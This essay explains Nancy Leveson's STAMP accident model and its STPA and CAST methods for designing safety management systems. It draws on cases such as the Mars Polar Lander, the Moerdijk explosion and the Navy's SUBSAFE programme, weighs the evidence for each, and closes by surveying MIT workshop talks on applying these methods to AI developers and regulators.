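# Designing safety management systems with STAMP, and their proposed use by AI developers

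## STAMP: safety as a problem of control

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a theory of why accidents happen. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it in the early 2000s for systems that depend heavily on software. In STAMP, a loss occurs when inadequate controls allow a system to go beyond its safe limits, which Leveson calls safety constraints. For example, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, and the pressure in a deep-water well must stay below a certain level. People, including managers and regulators, enforce these constraints as much as machines do, so the theory can also guide the design of an organisation's entire safety management system. Engineers use its methods mainly in aviation, defence and car making, and some researchers now propose them for companies that build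 the most capable AI models.

Leveson trained in computer science and knew nothing about "software safety" when, in her first week as a lecturer, a safety engineer at Hughes Aircraft phoned to ask about it for a torpedo project (Leveson, 2011). By around 2000 she was discouraged that engineers' diligent safety analyses seemed to have little effect on accidents, and she decided that the assumptions behind the analyses were at fault. She proposed a replacement in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, published in *Safety Science* in April 2004. *Engineering a Safer World* (copyright 2011, but dated 2012 in her later papers) turned the model into methods for design, operations and management. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a practical manual, followed in March 2018. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) describes her work as an extension of System Safety, a discipline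 that American aerospace and defence engineers created in the 1950s.

### The trouble with chains of failures

Most older methods treat an accident as a chain of events. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure and the fragments injure someone. To prevent the accident, engineers break the chain with a stronger tank, a barrier or a spare part. Leveson and Thomas accept that this works well enough for the electromechanical systems it was made for.

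Leveson's first objection in the 2004 paper is that a chain of events has no natural beginning. Investigators can always add an earlier event, and those looking for someone to blame tend to stop when they find a candidate. At Bhopal in 1984, a worker left out a slip disk during pipe washing, and the worst industrial accident in history followed. But the plant's owners had already shut off refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut the workforce, and a similar leak had occurred the year before. In Leveson's view, some other mistake would have set off the disaster if that one had not.

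Investigators also choose how to explain the links between events. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed R into the flight computer instead of ROZO. R was the code for a different radio beacon, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations of that step, from the pilot's failure to check the new course to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each explains the sequence of events, and an investigator who picks only one misses the lessons of the other six.

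Software makes the difficulty worse because it does what its designers specified, rather than wearing out or breaking at random. Sometimes the specification is unsafe, and an accident can then happen even though every part meets its requirements.

STAMP includes the chain of failures as a special case and adds these other causes. It still depends on the analyst's judgement. Leveson and Thomas call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst", who decides where its boundary lies. A boundary drawn too tightly can leave out the head office as easily as a short chain can.

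### The Mars Polar Lander and the control loop

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 as it descended to the planet. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown to avoid damage, and it used sensors in the legs to detect touchdown. These sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded, well above the ground. Leveson and Thomas describe this as expected behaviour that nobody had written into the software requirements. The software was not supposed to be running at that stage, but the programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. It interpreted the false signals as a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres up. The lander would have hit the surface at about 50 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*.

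The handbook slightly overstates the case by presenting this story as settled fact. *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* calls this the most probable cause, based on extensive tests, but no telemetry from the descent exists to confirm it. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory also thought other causes plausible, such as a loss of control or ground too rough for the design. The example still holds, because the tests did establish that the design contained the flaw.

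No part of the lander had to break for this to happen. What went wrong was a control loop, the basic unit of STAMP, which has five elements:

- The **controller** makes the decisions. Here it was the descent software.
- A **control action** is a command from the controller, such as "shut down the engines".
- The **controlled process** is whatever the command acts on, in this case the engines and the falling spacecraft.
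- **Feedback** is the information that comes back from the process. The leg sensors provided it.
- The **process model** is the controller's picture of the state of the process. For the lander the part that mattered was whether it had landed.

The lander's process model became false when the legs unfolded, and the software issued a command that would have been correct on the ground but destroyed the craft in the air. Redundancy, the usual remedy for failing parts, would not have helped, because a backup computer with the same software would have issued the same command. Engineers needed to change the requirements or the feedback so that noise from the legs could not register as a landing.

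### From software to managers and regulators

A human controller also has a process model, usually called a mental model, and the same loop describes a pilot, a plant manager or a government inspector. Leveson and Thomas arrange the loops in a hierarchy called the safety control structure, in which commands go down and feedback goes up. Higher-level commands include budgets, procedures and rules. An arrow in a diagram of this structure shows only that a channel exists, and the analyst has to assume that people will sometimes ignore the command or send misleading feedback. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) relates the loop to terms familiar to managers: responsibility belongs to the controller, authority consists of the control actions assigned to it, and accountability depends at least partly on feedback.

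The account of the lander's loss also extends to funding and management decisions. According to the Los Angeles Times, the official report estimated that NASA's failed Mars missions were underfunded by about 30%. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) discusses the missing descent telemetry under project and program decisions. In STAMP's terms, the people in charge lacked the feedback they needed to learn what had happened.

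Leveson's fullest recent example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance. An automatic system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as its designers intended, and the trapped gas raised the pressure. The operators, who had no reading of how fast the temperature was rising, thought the reactor was warming too slowly and added heat.

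Everyone involved, including the designers, believed that the chemical they were heating, ethylbenzene, could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but nobody repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed, a lapse in what engineers call management of change. Similar incidents at other Shell plants did not correct the belief at Moerdijk. Dutch regulators, short of resources, inspected the plant once a year, mostly to check that it had the right written procedures. So operators, designers, managers and inspectors all acted on a wrong or very incomplete understanding of the plant. Leveson had to guess at some of the management causes because the original investigators had not asked managers and designers why they made their decisions.

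### STPA and CAST

STAMP is a theory, and two methods apply it. Analysts use the first, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to find ways a loss could happen before one occurs. Leveson and Thomas teach it using an aircraft's brakes as the example, but the lander also works.

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will bring about a loss in the worst conditions. For the lander, the loss is the mission and the hazard is reaching the surface too fast. Turned around, the hazard gives a safety constraint: the craft must touch down below a certain speed.
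2. They draw the control structure, with each controller's responsibilities, commands and feedback.
3. They go through every command and ask when it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities: the controller fails to give it, gives it in the wrong circumstances, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. Shutting down the engines is unsafe in mid-air, and so is failing to shut them down after landing.
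4. They work out loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe one might not take effect. "The legs send a false signal as they unfold" is a scenario of this sort, and it leads straight to a missing requirement.

STPA is a worst-case method, so in the third step analysts do not consider how probable the unsafe command is or whether a safeguard would catch it. They can start using STPA before a detailed design exists, when changes are still cheap.

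Investigators use Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) to examine the same control structure after an accident or near miss. They try to explain why each controller's actions made sense to it at the time and why the structure as a whole did not prevent the loss, so the inquiry is not limited to the last person who operated the controls.

According to the handbook, STPA found all the hazard scenarios that older methods found in every evaluation, and many more. Leveson is more cautious in her 2026 paper, where she acknowledges that there are very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, the process industry's standard method. The best of them, in her judgement, concerned a fertiliser plant that had suffered a hydrogen fire. Two expert teams, neither of which knew about the fire, analysed the design. The HAZOP team produced 436 recommended actions but missed a valve function that contributed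 to the fire. The STPA team anticipated the causes with less than half the people and less than half the time. This is a good result, but it comes from a single plant and does not show whether a company organised on STAMP principles has fewer accidents.

### Risk without likelihoods

Engineers usually define risk as the severity of a harm combined with its likelihood. Many organisations plot the two on a grid, called a risk matrix, and give most attention to harms that are both severe and likely. Leveson and Thomas instead define risk by "the effectiveness of the controls used to enforce safe system behavior". Under their definition, an engineer assessing the lander would ask what in the design stops a false touchdown signal from cutting the engines, rather than estimate how likely such a signal is.

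Leveson avoids likelihoods because she thinks nobody can estimate them for the systems that matter. Past frequencies are a guide only if the future resembles the past, and people build new systems because they want something different. A mistaken software requirement has no known failure rate. Even for hardware, the figures can mislead badly. The maker of one type of aircraft battery calculated that cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. People also tend to call an event unlikely when they cannot easily imagine how it would happen, and others seldom challenge a number once somebody has written it down.

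Leveson's main case study in her 2019 article, *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, is the Black Hawk helicopter. She reports that the official assessment rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable. The assessors had relied on duplicate hardware and rigorous programming, neither of which corrects a bad requirement. An STPA study of the helicopter found realistic ways that every failure rated improbable could occur. Leveson calls this evidence anecdotal, and she knows of no scientific evaluation of the risk matrix's accuracy. Her argument about new systems and software is still strong, and it does not depend on the helicopter.

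Managers still have to decide what to fix first, as Leveson herself has acknowledged. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) note in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that an agency which always put safety first would never launch a spacecraft. The Space Shuttle had just over 4,000 critical components and flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems. Managers in that position need some way to rank problems, and "make the controls effective" does not give them one.

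Leveson proposes ranking hazards by how strongly designers can control their causes. Her example scale has four levels, from strongest to weakest: design can eliminate the cause; design can reduce it; the system or its operators can detect the problem and limit the damage; or the only controls are training and procedures. Others at MIT have adopted the idea. Yoo and Gregorian (2021), in slides for the 2021 STAMP workshop, keep the matrix but replace probability with "mitigation effectiveness", and the thesis *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021) makes the same change to the US defence department's matrix.

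This is an improvement for new technology, because engineers can inspect a control more readily than a forecast. But two hazards with equally weak controls get the same rank even if the conditions for one arise every day and the conditions for the other arise once in ten years. Leveson also concedes that the scale assumes stronger controls make a hazard less likely, so it still relies indirectly on likelihood. She objects to predicted frequencies, not to counting past accidents, and Dulac and colleagues say that accident rates over a common period are the proper way to compare organisations. Where good records exist for a stable piece of equipment, there seems little reason to discard them.

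### The three parts of a safety management system

If risk depends on controls, and many of the controls are managers, somebody has to design the management too. Leveson calls the result a safety management system. In her view, every organisation that builds or runs dangerous technology has one, whether or not anyone planned it, and some of these systems do more harm than good. She divides a safety management system into three parts.

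The first is the safety culture, which she defines, following the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, as the values and assumptions behind decisions that affect safety. Written policies only reflect the culture, and employees soon notice when managers don't follow them. The second is the safety control structure, which applies the same hierarchy of loops to the organisation itself. It sets out who is responsible for what, with what authority, and who checks. The third is the safety information system, which gets the necessary facts to the people who decide. The parts depend on one another. Even with good intentions and a clear chain of command, managers at Moerdijk could still have approved the restart if news of the earlier incidents never reached them.

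Leveson and Thomas object that companies often use "safety management system" as another name for risk management. Risk management is the technical work of identifying and analysing hazards and using the results to reduce losses. It includes STPA and leading indicators (early signs that an assumption behind the design no longer holds), but it is only one activity within the larger system. A company with excellent hazard analysts can still manage safety badly if the people who set its budgets and deadlines never have to act on what the analysts find.

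## Roles, feedback and change in a safety management system

Leveson and Thomas list about fifty safety responsibilities that somebody has to hold, but leave each company to assign them, as STAMP has no standard organisation chart for safety. Senior managers, for example, write the safety policy and set up a procedure for settling disputes between engineers and project managers. Development teams keep a log of known hazards and record the assumptions behind the design. The people who run the finished system need special procedures for restarting equipment after maintenance, as the operators at Moerdijk were doing when the reactor exploded. Each responsibility has to come with matching authority, accountability and feedback.

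### Who holds the responsibility

Leveson argues that someone specific must be responsible for making sure that safety work gets done, though she also wants all employees to care about safety and report problems. Many companies tell their staff that safety is everyone's responsibility, which she considers a well-meant mistake. Her example is the American ballistic missile programme of the 1950s, whose managers thought safety so important that they made it everybody's job without assigning it to anyone in particular. Many incidents followed, especially at the interfaces between subsystems, presumably because each team looked only at its own part.

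Leveson and Thomas also oppose pushing safety down to the lowest level, a policy they associate with organisations that have many accidents. Its supporters argue that the people closest to the equipment know it best. Leveson and Thomas reply that these people know their own part in detail but cannot see how it affects the others, and that they tend to think in the short term. This is a good argument for giving senior managers a role, but it assumes information reaches them. In 2006 an aircraft took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed. Leveson recounts that managers had earlier ordered the airport's air traffic control to cut the tower's budget and to staff the tower and the radar separately. Local managers could not do both, so they cut the budget, and their superiors never learned that the two orders conflicted.

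Leveson thinks safety specialists should mostly work inside engineering, because designers can remove a hazard cheaply only early on. She calls the quality assurance department the worst place for them, since it checks work that others have finished and often lacks the prestige to influence decisions. NASA centralised safety there, which she thinks helped weaken its safety culture before the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003.

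But engineers inside a project also feel pressure to meet its deadlines, so Leveson adds an independent group whose head can speak directly to top management. Otherwise, people in between can soften or leave out bad news. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which exploded in 2010, felt able to raise concerns with managers on the rig but feared reprisals if they went to the division or head office.

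None of this works without support from senior leaders. Leveson and Thomas's business example is Paul O'Neill, who became chief executive of the aluminium company Alcoa in 1989 and announced a goal of zero injuries. They report that Alcoa's profits reached a record within a year and stayed high until he retired in 2000, and that the company became one of the safest in the world.

This is weak evidence for their design. They chose the case because it turned out well, they give no source for it, and a company's profits depend on many things besides safety. The case also concerns injuries to workers, and Leveson herself warns that figures such as days without a lost-time accident do not show whether a complex system is safe.

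### SUBSAFE and the separation of powers

Leveson's most detailed example is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. In April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank with all 129 people aboard, probably after a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. During her last overhaul, the shipyard had tested 145 of her roughly 3,000 silver-brazed joints, as many as it could without delaying her, and found 14% of those substandard. She went to sea even though that rate implied more than 400 substandard joints in total.

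The Navy created SUBSAFE 54 days after the loss and kept its aims narrow. The programme exists to keep water out of the hull and to make sure that a flooding submarine can recover. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor. SUBSAFE divides power among three bodies of equal standing:

- The **programme manager** is responsible for cost, schedule and quality, but can choose only among options that the technical authority accepts.
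- The **independent technical authority** sets the technical standards and decides which options are acceptable.
- The **safety and quality assurance office** checks that the other two, and the shipyards, comply with the requirements.

For example, a programme manager who wants a cheaper valve has to ask the technical authority whether it is acceptable. The safety office then checks that the shipyard fitted the approved valve and has the records to prove it. The records must contain facts verifiable by observation, measurement or test; estimates of probability do not count. The Navy will not certify a submarine without these records, even if the shipyard did the work well.

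The Navy's testimony supports Leveson's account of the results. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years, and had never lost one certified under SUBSAFE. Leveson counts 15 earlier losses and reports no loss of a certified submarine up to about 2011.

The comparison slightly overstates the programme's effect, because the rate of losses had already fallen. Only three of the losses on Leveson's list happened between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE, or about one every six years. At that rate the Navy would have lost about six more submarines by 2003. It lost one, so the improvement still looks real. Its cause is harder to identify, because after Thresher the Navy also changed the submarines themselves, for example by adding levers that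 let the crew shut off seawater from a central panel. And according to Sullivan, the safety office became an independent organisation only in 1985, so the separation of powers in its present form cannot explain the improvement in the first two decades.

The only submarine lost after 1963 was the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. The loss is weak evidence of whether SUBSAFE works, because Sullivan testified that the programme would not have prevented it, and Leveson says in the book that one of the Scorpion's own torpedoes probably exploded on board. Elsewhere in the book, she uses the loss to show the harm a single waiver can do, since the Navy had put off the submarine's SUBSAFE inspections to shorten an overhaul.

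The Navy deferred SUBSAFE inspections because they kept submarines out of service, although Leveson calls the conflict between safety and other goals a myth, at least in the long term. She also writes that the Navy has waived no SUBSAFE requirement since 1967. Sullivan described a less absolute rule, under which technical authorities may approve exceptions after judging the risk. A company could copy that rule more easily, since it mainly specifies who can approve an exception.

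### Audits, investigations and reports

Managers have three main ways to learn whether their controls work, and one is the audit. Leveson wants auditors to start from the safety constraints, check whether they still hold, and compare what managers believe with what happens at every level of the organisation. Until 1986, SUBSAFE's auditors looked only at individual ships. They now also visit headquarters every two years, and admirals have to correct the faults the auditors find, like everybody else.

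A typical SUBSAFE audit team has 20 to 30 members, about 80% of them from other parts of the programme. Leveson prefers this to hiring an outside firm, which may go easy on a client to keep the contract. Colleagues may also go easy on one another, especially if they expect the people they audit to audit them later. SUBSAFE has some protection against this because its auditors work from detailed written requirements and a separate office oversees compliance. An organisation that copied the peer audits without these safeguards would have less protection against lenient auditing.

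Managers should not investigate incidents in their own chain of command. Leveson and Thomas recommend trained investigators with their own budget, who report to someone outside the management structure involved. Someone must then check that the fixes worked. If the same cause recurs, the investigators also need to find out why the earlier fix failed.

Accident reports often show that somebody had noticed the problem but had not used the official reporting system. Leveson would rather find out what is wrong with the system than make the usual recommendation of more training. People stop reporting when the form is awkward, when they never hear back, or when they fear blame. On one large air traffic control project, staff could report a problem just by copying a safety address into the email they would have sent anyway. Leveson also wants the organisation to acknowledge each report, thank the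 person who made it, and later tell them what it did in response.

Badly chosen incentives can make this feedback falsely reassuring. In the California construction industry, employers rewarded the workers who reported the fewest incidents. This gave workers a reason to hide small accidents and near misses, so managers thought the sites were becoming safer and did nothing about the causes.

### The safety information system

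The safety information system holds the results of this work, along with the hazard log, the design assumptions and the progress of each corrective action. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a shared process model that people can use to update their own picture of the system. To design it, a company starts with each person's responsibilities and works out what that person needs to know, and when. An engineer planning maintenance, for instance, needs to know which parts the hazard analysis identified as critical.

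The Challenger disaster of 1986 shows what happens when this link is missing. The space shuttle's booster rockets had duplicate seals, called O-rings, and the safety of the design depended on one still working if the other failed. Scientific checks had disproved that assumption many years before the launch, but nobody recorded the change in the database at the NASA centre where, according to Leveson and Thomas, managers decided to launch. More data would not have solved this. The shuttle programme was gathering 600 metrics a month before the loss of Columbia.

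The evidence for this part of the design is somewhat better than a success story because it compares safe and unsafe companies. Leveson cites research by Kjellan on companies that differed in safety but were similar in other respects. Top management's concern for safety distinguished the two groups best, and an effective safety information system came second. Comparisons like this don't show whether the information system made the companies safer or whether careful companies tend to build good information systems.

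### Planned changes

Most accidents happen after some kind of change, so the information also has to stay correct as the system changes. For planned changes, including temporary ones, companies use management of change procedures, in which someone checks the effect on safety before the change goes ahead. Most industries already have these procedures, but people often skip them. Leveson wants managers to be held accountable for ignoring them even when no accident follows. She also wants someone to find out why people skip them, and to simplify them if they are too slow.

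If engineers cannot tell which design features protect against which hazards, they may have to repeat much of the original analysis for a small modification. STPA reduces this work by linking each hazard to the unsafe commands that could cause it, those commands to the scenarios that could lead to them, and those scenarios to the design features that address them.

Leveson and Thomas illustrate the links with TCAS, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them how to avoid it. Among other requirements, TCAS must protect two aircraft approaching each other horizontally at up to 1,200 knots. The designers derived this number from the assumption that commercial aircraft fly at no more than 600 knots. If a manufacturer proposes a faster aircraft, engineers can follow the links from that assumption to the design decisions that depend on it and re-examine those first. They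 can do this only if the original team recorded the links, which is extra work for people who may never benefit from it.

### Assumptions and leading indicators

Some changes are unplanned, such as a night shift gradually losing staff or operators starting to take a shortcut, and nobody fills in a change form for them. To catch these changes, Leveson and Thomas adapt a method that the research organisation RAND developed for US Army planners in the late 1980s. The designers list the assumptions that must remain true for the system to be safe, and the organisation derives its leading indicators from that list. Leveson and Thomas have little faith in general indicators, such as a growing maintenance backlog, because the assumptions that matter differ from one design to the next.

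The belief at Moerdijk that liquid ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst was one such assumption. According to *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk*, an article from the Dutch engineering institute KIVI, it rested on a 1977 test at 130°C. Shell later ran a programme of tests for runaway reactions. Testing this reaction could have disproved the belief, but the programme left it out because everyone considered the liquid inert, as a Shell safety engineer explains in KIVI's *Boom what happened*.

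Shell could first have caught the mistake when it switched to an improved catalyst. The *Moerdijk incident summary* from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) recommends a rigorous review before any change to plant or procedures. The earlier accidents were a second chance. Leveson and Thomas count two previous explosions at Shell plants that involved this catalyst, and they argue that the first should have been enough to make Shell question the assumption. IChemE mentions a similar incident at a sister plant. The Dutch investigators also concluded that Shell had not learned from previous incidents (DutchNews.nl, 2019). The 2014 explosion threw debris up to 800 metres but only slightly injured two workers, which a prosecutor attributed to luck.

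Leveson and Thomas want the record of each leading indicator to state four things. For Moerdijk it could have looked like this:

- **Assumption:** ethylbenzene does not react with the catalyst during start-up.
- **How to check it:** repeat the laboratory test, and review incidents at every plant that uses the catalyst.
- **When to check it:** when the catalyst or the start-up procedure changes, and after any unexplained heating or explosion.
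- **What to do if it is false:** stop using the procedure until engineers have redesigned it.

The last entry matters because managers under pressure tend to explain away bad news. This is harder when they have already agreed on a response, and harder still when someone outside the project is responsible for starting that response.

Such a record is easier to write after an explosion than before one, because a large plant depends on a great many assumptions and it is hard to know which ones deserve attention. Leveson and Thomas suggest that designers enforce as many as possible through the design, and that the organisation check many of the others only when a particular event casts doubt on them. As evidence that the method is practical, Leveson says that she wrote the TCAS specification, including its assumptions, alone in her spare time over a few months. Her example shows that recording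 assumptions can take little time, but it doesn't cover the work of checking them for decades.

The designers of TCAS, for example, assumed that pilots would follow its instructions when an air traffic controller's instructions conflicted with them, and that airlines would train pilots to do so. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after receiving conflicting instructions. The airline involved had not given its pilots that training for a long time. Apparently nobody was responsible for checking that airlines provided the training, or whoever was responsible was not checking.

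### When nothing goes wrong

A long run without accidents makes all these controls harder to maintain. People tend to judge danger by how often something has gone wrong recently. If the controls work well, people see few accidents, conclude that the danger is small, and start to cut back on the controls. Usually no accident follows for a while, which seems to confirm their conclusion.

Leveson finds this pattern at NASA before the loss of Columbia. The head of human spaceflight saw that engineers were finding and fixing many problems, and concluded that risk had fallen by more than a factor of five. A 1995 report recommended cutting back on safety staff and activities. The shuttle programme also changed its rules so that engineers no longer had to revisit a hazard after an anomaly, only when the design changed, which in effect removed a leading indicator. Foam kept falling off the fuel tank,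 a known hazard, and in 2003 it destroyed the shuttle.

Leveson's remedy is to give managers regular information about the state of the controls, so they do not have to infer it from the number of accidents. SUBSAFE also keeps the Thresher in people's memories through yearly training, at which, Sullivan testified, staff hear a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Even so, reviews in the mid-1980s found that past success had made people complacent and that they were beginning to treat firm requirements as goals. The Navy discovered this through audits and lesser incidents, before it lost a certified submarine. This is probably the best evidence in SUBSAFE's history that the feedback works.

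NASA set up a similar independent technical authority after the loss of Columbia, but Leveson and Thomas note that the US Government Accountability Office later found that it had degraded. They recommend treating the authority's independence as another assumption to write down and check, with a response ready in case project managers begin to ignore it.

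## What the MIT workshops offer AI developers and regulators

Leveson's best examples come from submarines, spacecraft and chemical plants. The main source of newer examples from software and AI is the MIT STAMP Workshop, an annual meeting where people who use STAMP present their work. It is free and open to anyone who registers. An MIT research partnership called PSASS runs the workshop, and its hosts are Leveson and John Thomas, who co-developed STPA and wrote the handbook with her. Moreira and Lahoz (2025), in *Key Insights and Findings from the STAMP Workshops at MIT*, report that it began in 2012 with a small group, mostly from aerospace and universities, and had drawn people from 97 countries by 2024. Boeing, General Motors, Google, the US Air Force and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have taken part.

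The two most recent meetings were held online in September 2025 and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in March 2026. The MIT STAMP Workshop's *2025 STAMP Workshop Program / Schedule* (2025) lists 22 titled talks for the September meeting, two of them mainly about harms from AI. Moreira and Lahoz count AI among the method's unsolved problems. Analysts still need better techniques for systems that can respond differently to the same input and whose decisions are opaque.

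### AI incidents and harms

Matthew Walsh and David Schulker, of Carnegie Mellon University, applied CAST to nearly 100 recorded incidents involving AI. The losses included deaths, property damage and loss of freedom. In their abstract for the MIT STAMP Workshop, they call CAST an effective way to find recommendations that reduce AI risks.

That is a large set of cases, but the abstract mentions no comparison with another method and no evidence that anyone has acted on the recommendations. Leveson's CAST study of Moerdijk involved some guesswork even after an official investigation. Few AI incidents are officially investigated, so Walsh and Schulker probably had to guess more often.

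Shalaleh Rismani and AJung Moon of McGill University, with Roel Dobbe and others at Delft University of Technology, used STPA to look for possible sociotechnical harms in three case studies of AI systems. These harms depend on both the technology and how people and institutions use it. In their abstract, they mention three insights and a list of difficulties but don't describe either. One of the keywords is "system boundary", which suggests that some of the difficulty lies in deciding what the system includes. Someone analysing a hiring tool, for instance, has to decide whether to include only the software and the recruiter or also the rejected applicants.

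In March 2026, *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) reported a harder test of the method. One team attacked an imaginary swarm of drones guarding a military base and another defended it, with AI models doing most of the work and one person supervising. The defenders used a version of STPA adapted for security to predict attacks and choose countermeasures. The attackers, who knew less about the system, came up with 21 attacks. The defenders had failed to anticipate 11 of them, and 10 would have succeeded at least partly. Because the drones left their route to investigate anything ambiguous, one attack lured them away from the real intruders.

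The presenters conclude that the method lets defenders anticipate attacks, though it anticipated about half of them. An AI developer should expect a single STPA study to leave gaps, particularly when attackers are looking for them.

### Management at Google and a product at Amazon

Among the technology companies, Google has come closest to analysing its own management. Garrett Holthaus and Ben Ram applied STPA to the way the company ran one of its programmes. The work took three people only 45 hours in total. According to the MIT STAMP Workshop abstract, they clarified the programme's goals and found responsibilities that were unclear or that nobody held. Leveson describes the same kind of gap in the ballistic missile programme of the 1950s. The abstract does not name the Google programme or report whether the company then reassigned the responsibilities.

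Google's other talks mostly concern its products and services. In the training session *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026) reported that Google engineers found seven critical flaws in 26 hours of work on a design that was already approved and ready to ship. They believe this prevented an outage for every user in a region.

In the session's main exercise, an engineer has to decide whether to withdraw a faulty software release. Participants had to explain why the engineer might leave it running despite seeing accurate error reports. One of the sample answers was a company culture that values fast development over withdrawing a release. Analyzing a technical procedure can therefore lead back to management. An AI company could likewise ask why its staff might leave a faulty model running despite seeing accurate error reports.

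The Amazon talk, *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), presents a safety supervisor for warehouse robots that carry goods and use AI to recognise what is near them. Negri first applied STPA to a design without the supervisor and found nine unsafe control actions, often in situations where nothing had broken. In one scenario, the robot fails to detect workers in yellow vests because its training data did not prepare it for them. In another, 50 robots share a system meant for 20, and the processing delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds.

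The supervisor is a layer of software between the human operator and the robot's navigation. It monitors for unfamiliar inputs and declining accuracy, and slows the robot in stages, whereas the original design could only continue or make an emergency stop. Negri's slides list all eight safety requirements as satisfied. That claim is only about the design, because Amazon had not yet scheduled the first pilot, a 30-day trial with ten robots.

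None of the 22 titled talks from September 2025, and none of the March 2026 presentations described here, presented a safety management system designed for a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models). The online programme lists one slot on 25 September 2025 with the industry label "Internet" but no title. Google trains frontier models, but its known talks cover other subjects, such as an error in Google Maps, a backdoor in widely used open-source software, and testing live systems by deliberately disturbing them (*The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering*, 2026).

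The nearest designs are for other kinds of organisation. *Designing an Effective SMS* (Leveson, 2025), a tutorial from an earlier workshop that spring, gives general advice and questions for managers in any industry. In September 2025 MIT also published a safety management system for the software used in American veterans' hospitals. A companion study found seven weaknesses in how the hospitals' parent department oversees that software, including feedback that arrived late or went unused and clinical rules that no one was responsible for. An AI company could well have the same weaknesses, but someone would have to study the company to find out.

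It might also take much longer than 45 hours. Poole (2026) told the workshop in *STPA Adoption in a Large Defence Organisation* that BAE Systems Submarines had produced no formal STPA outputs after 18 months, although he considered the effort one of the most valuable things the company had done.

### What aviation regulators found

The most thorough evaluation by regulators comes from aviation. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project in which about 20 experts learned STPA and tried it on real aircraft systems that had already gone through the standard safety process. The experts came from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the UN's civil aviation body (ICAO), Brazil's regulator (ANAC) and NASA. They then compared their results with the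 standard analyses and with problems in service that neither they nor the original analysts had known about.

The experts found flaws that the standard process had missed. All of them thought STPA was better at exposing assumptions about automation and human behavior. Most believed it would have caught the problems behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes more reliably than current practice.

The findings come mainly from surveys of participants, who had learned about the 737 MAX with hindsight. The agencies did not adopt the findings as official positions, and the project did not test STPA on a full certification or a safety management system. Some FAA staff in earlier classes liked the method but did not see how a regulator, rather than a manufacturer, would use it directly.

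The report also describes a 2014 case in which Rolls-Royce applied STPA to an engine control system that had passed its reviews and flown for two years. Rolls-Royce found a way for a catastrophic fault to arise, along with 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour. Regulators later approved similar systems that manufacturers had developed without STPA. Thomas and Van Houdt report that both engines of an aircraft shut down on two separate occasions, in the way the analysis had predicted. A correct prediction is much stronger evidence than a survey, but the main source for the match between the prediction and the shutdowns is Thomas's own 2023 presentation.

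The experts also noticed a problem that would matter for AI. A company that uses a more powerful method may find new hazards, and telling the regulator about them could delay approval. Unless the regulator asks for such an analysis, the company has little reason to share it.

British regulators have used STPA to decide what rules to write. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick and Chris Booth of the UK Civil Aviation Authority, with a colleague, spent 18 months analysing electric aircraft that take off and land vertically, often called air taxis. They identified more than 50 high-priority areas where the UK needs to develop regulations. This is perhaps the most useful precedent for AI regulators, because they did the analysis before the aircraft were in routine service. The number of areas does not show that the resulting rules will be good, or that another method would have found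 fewer.

Independent comparisons are harder to find. Thomas, who co-developed STPA, is the lead author of the aviation evaluation and an author of a blind comparison with HAZOP, probably the fertiliser-plant study that Leveson considers the best available. The evaluation's appendix lists 60 uses of STPA in aviation, many by companies such as Boeing and Embraer that have no obvious stake in the method. But most of these companies presented their results at the MIT workshop, and a company that tried STPA and gave up would have little reason to give a talk there. In September 2025, engineers at Airbus Protect, a safety consultancy within Airbus, reported that they had found serious flaws in a drone that inspects aircraft, but stressed how much time the analysis took.

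### Is AI only a component?

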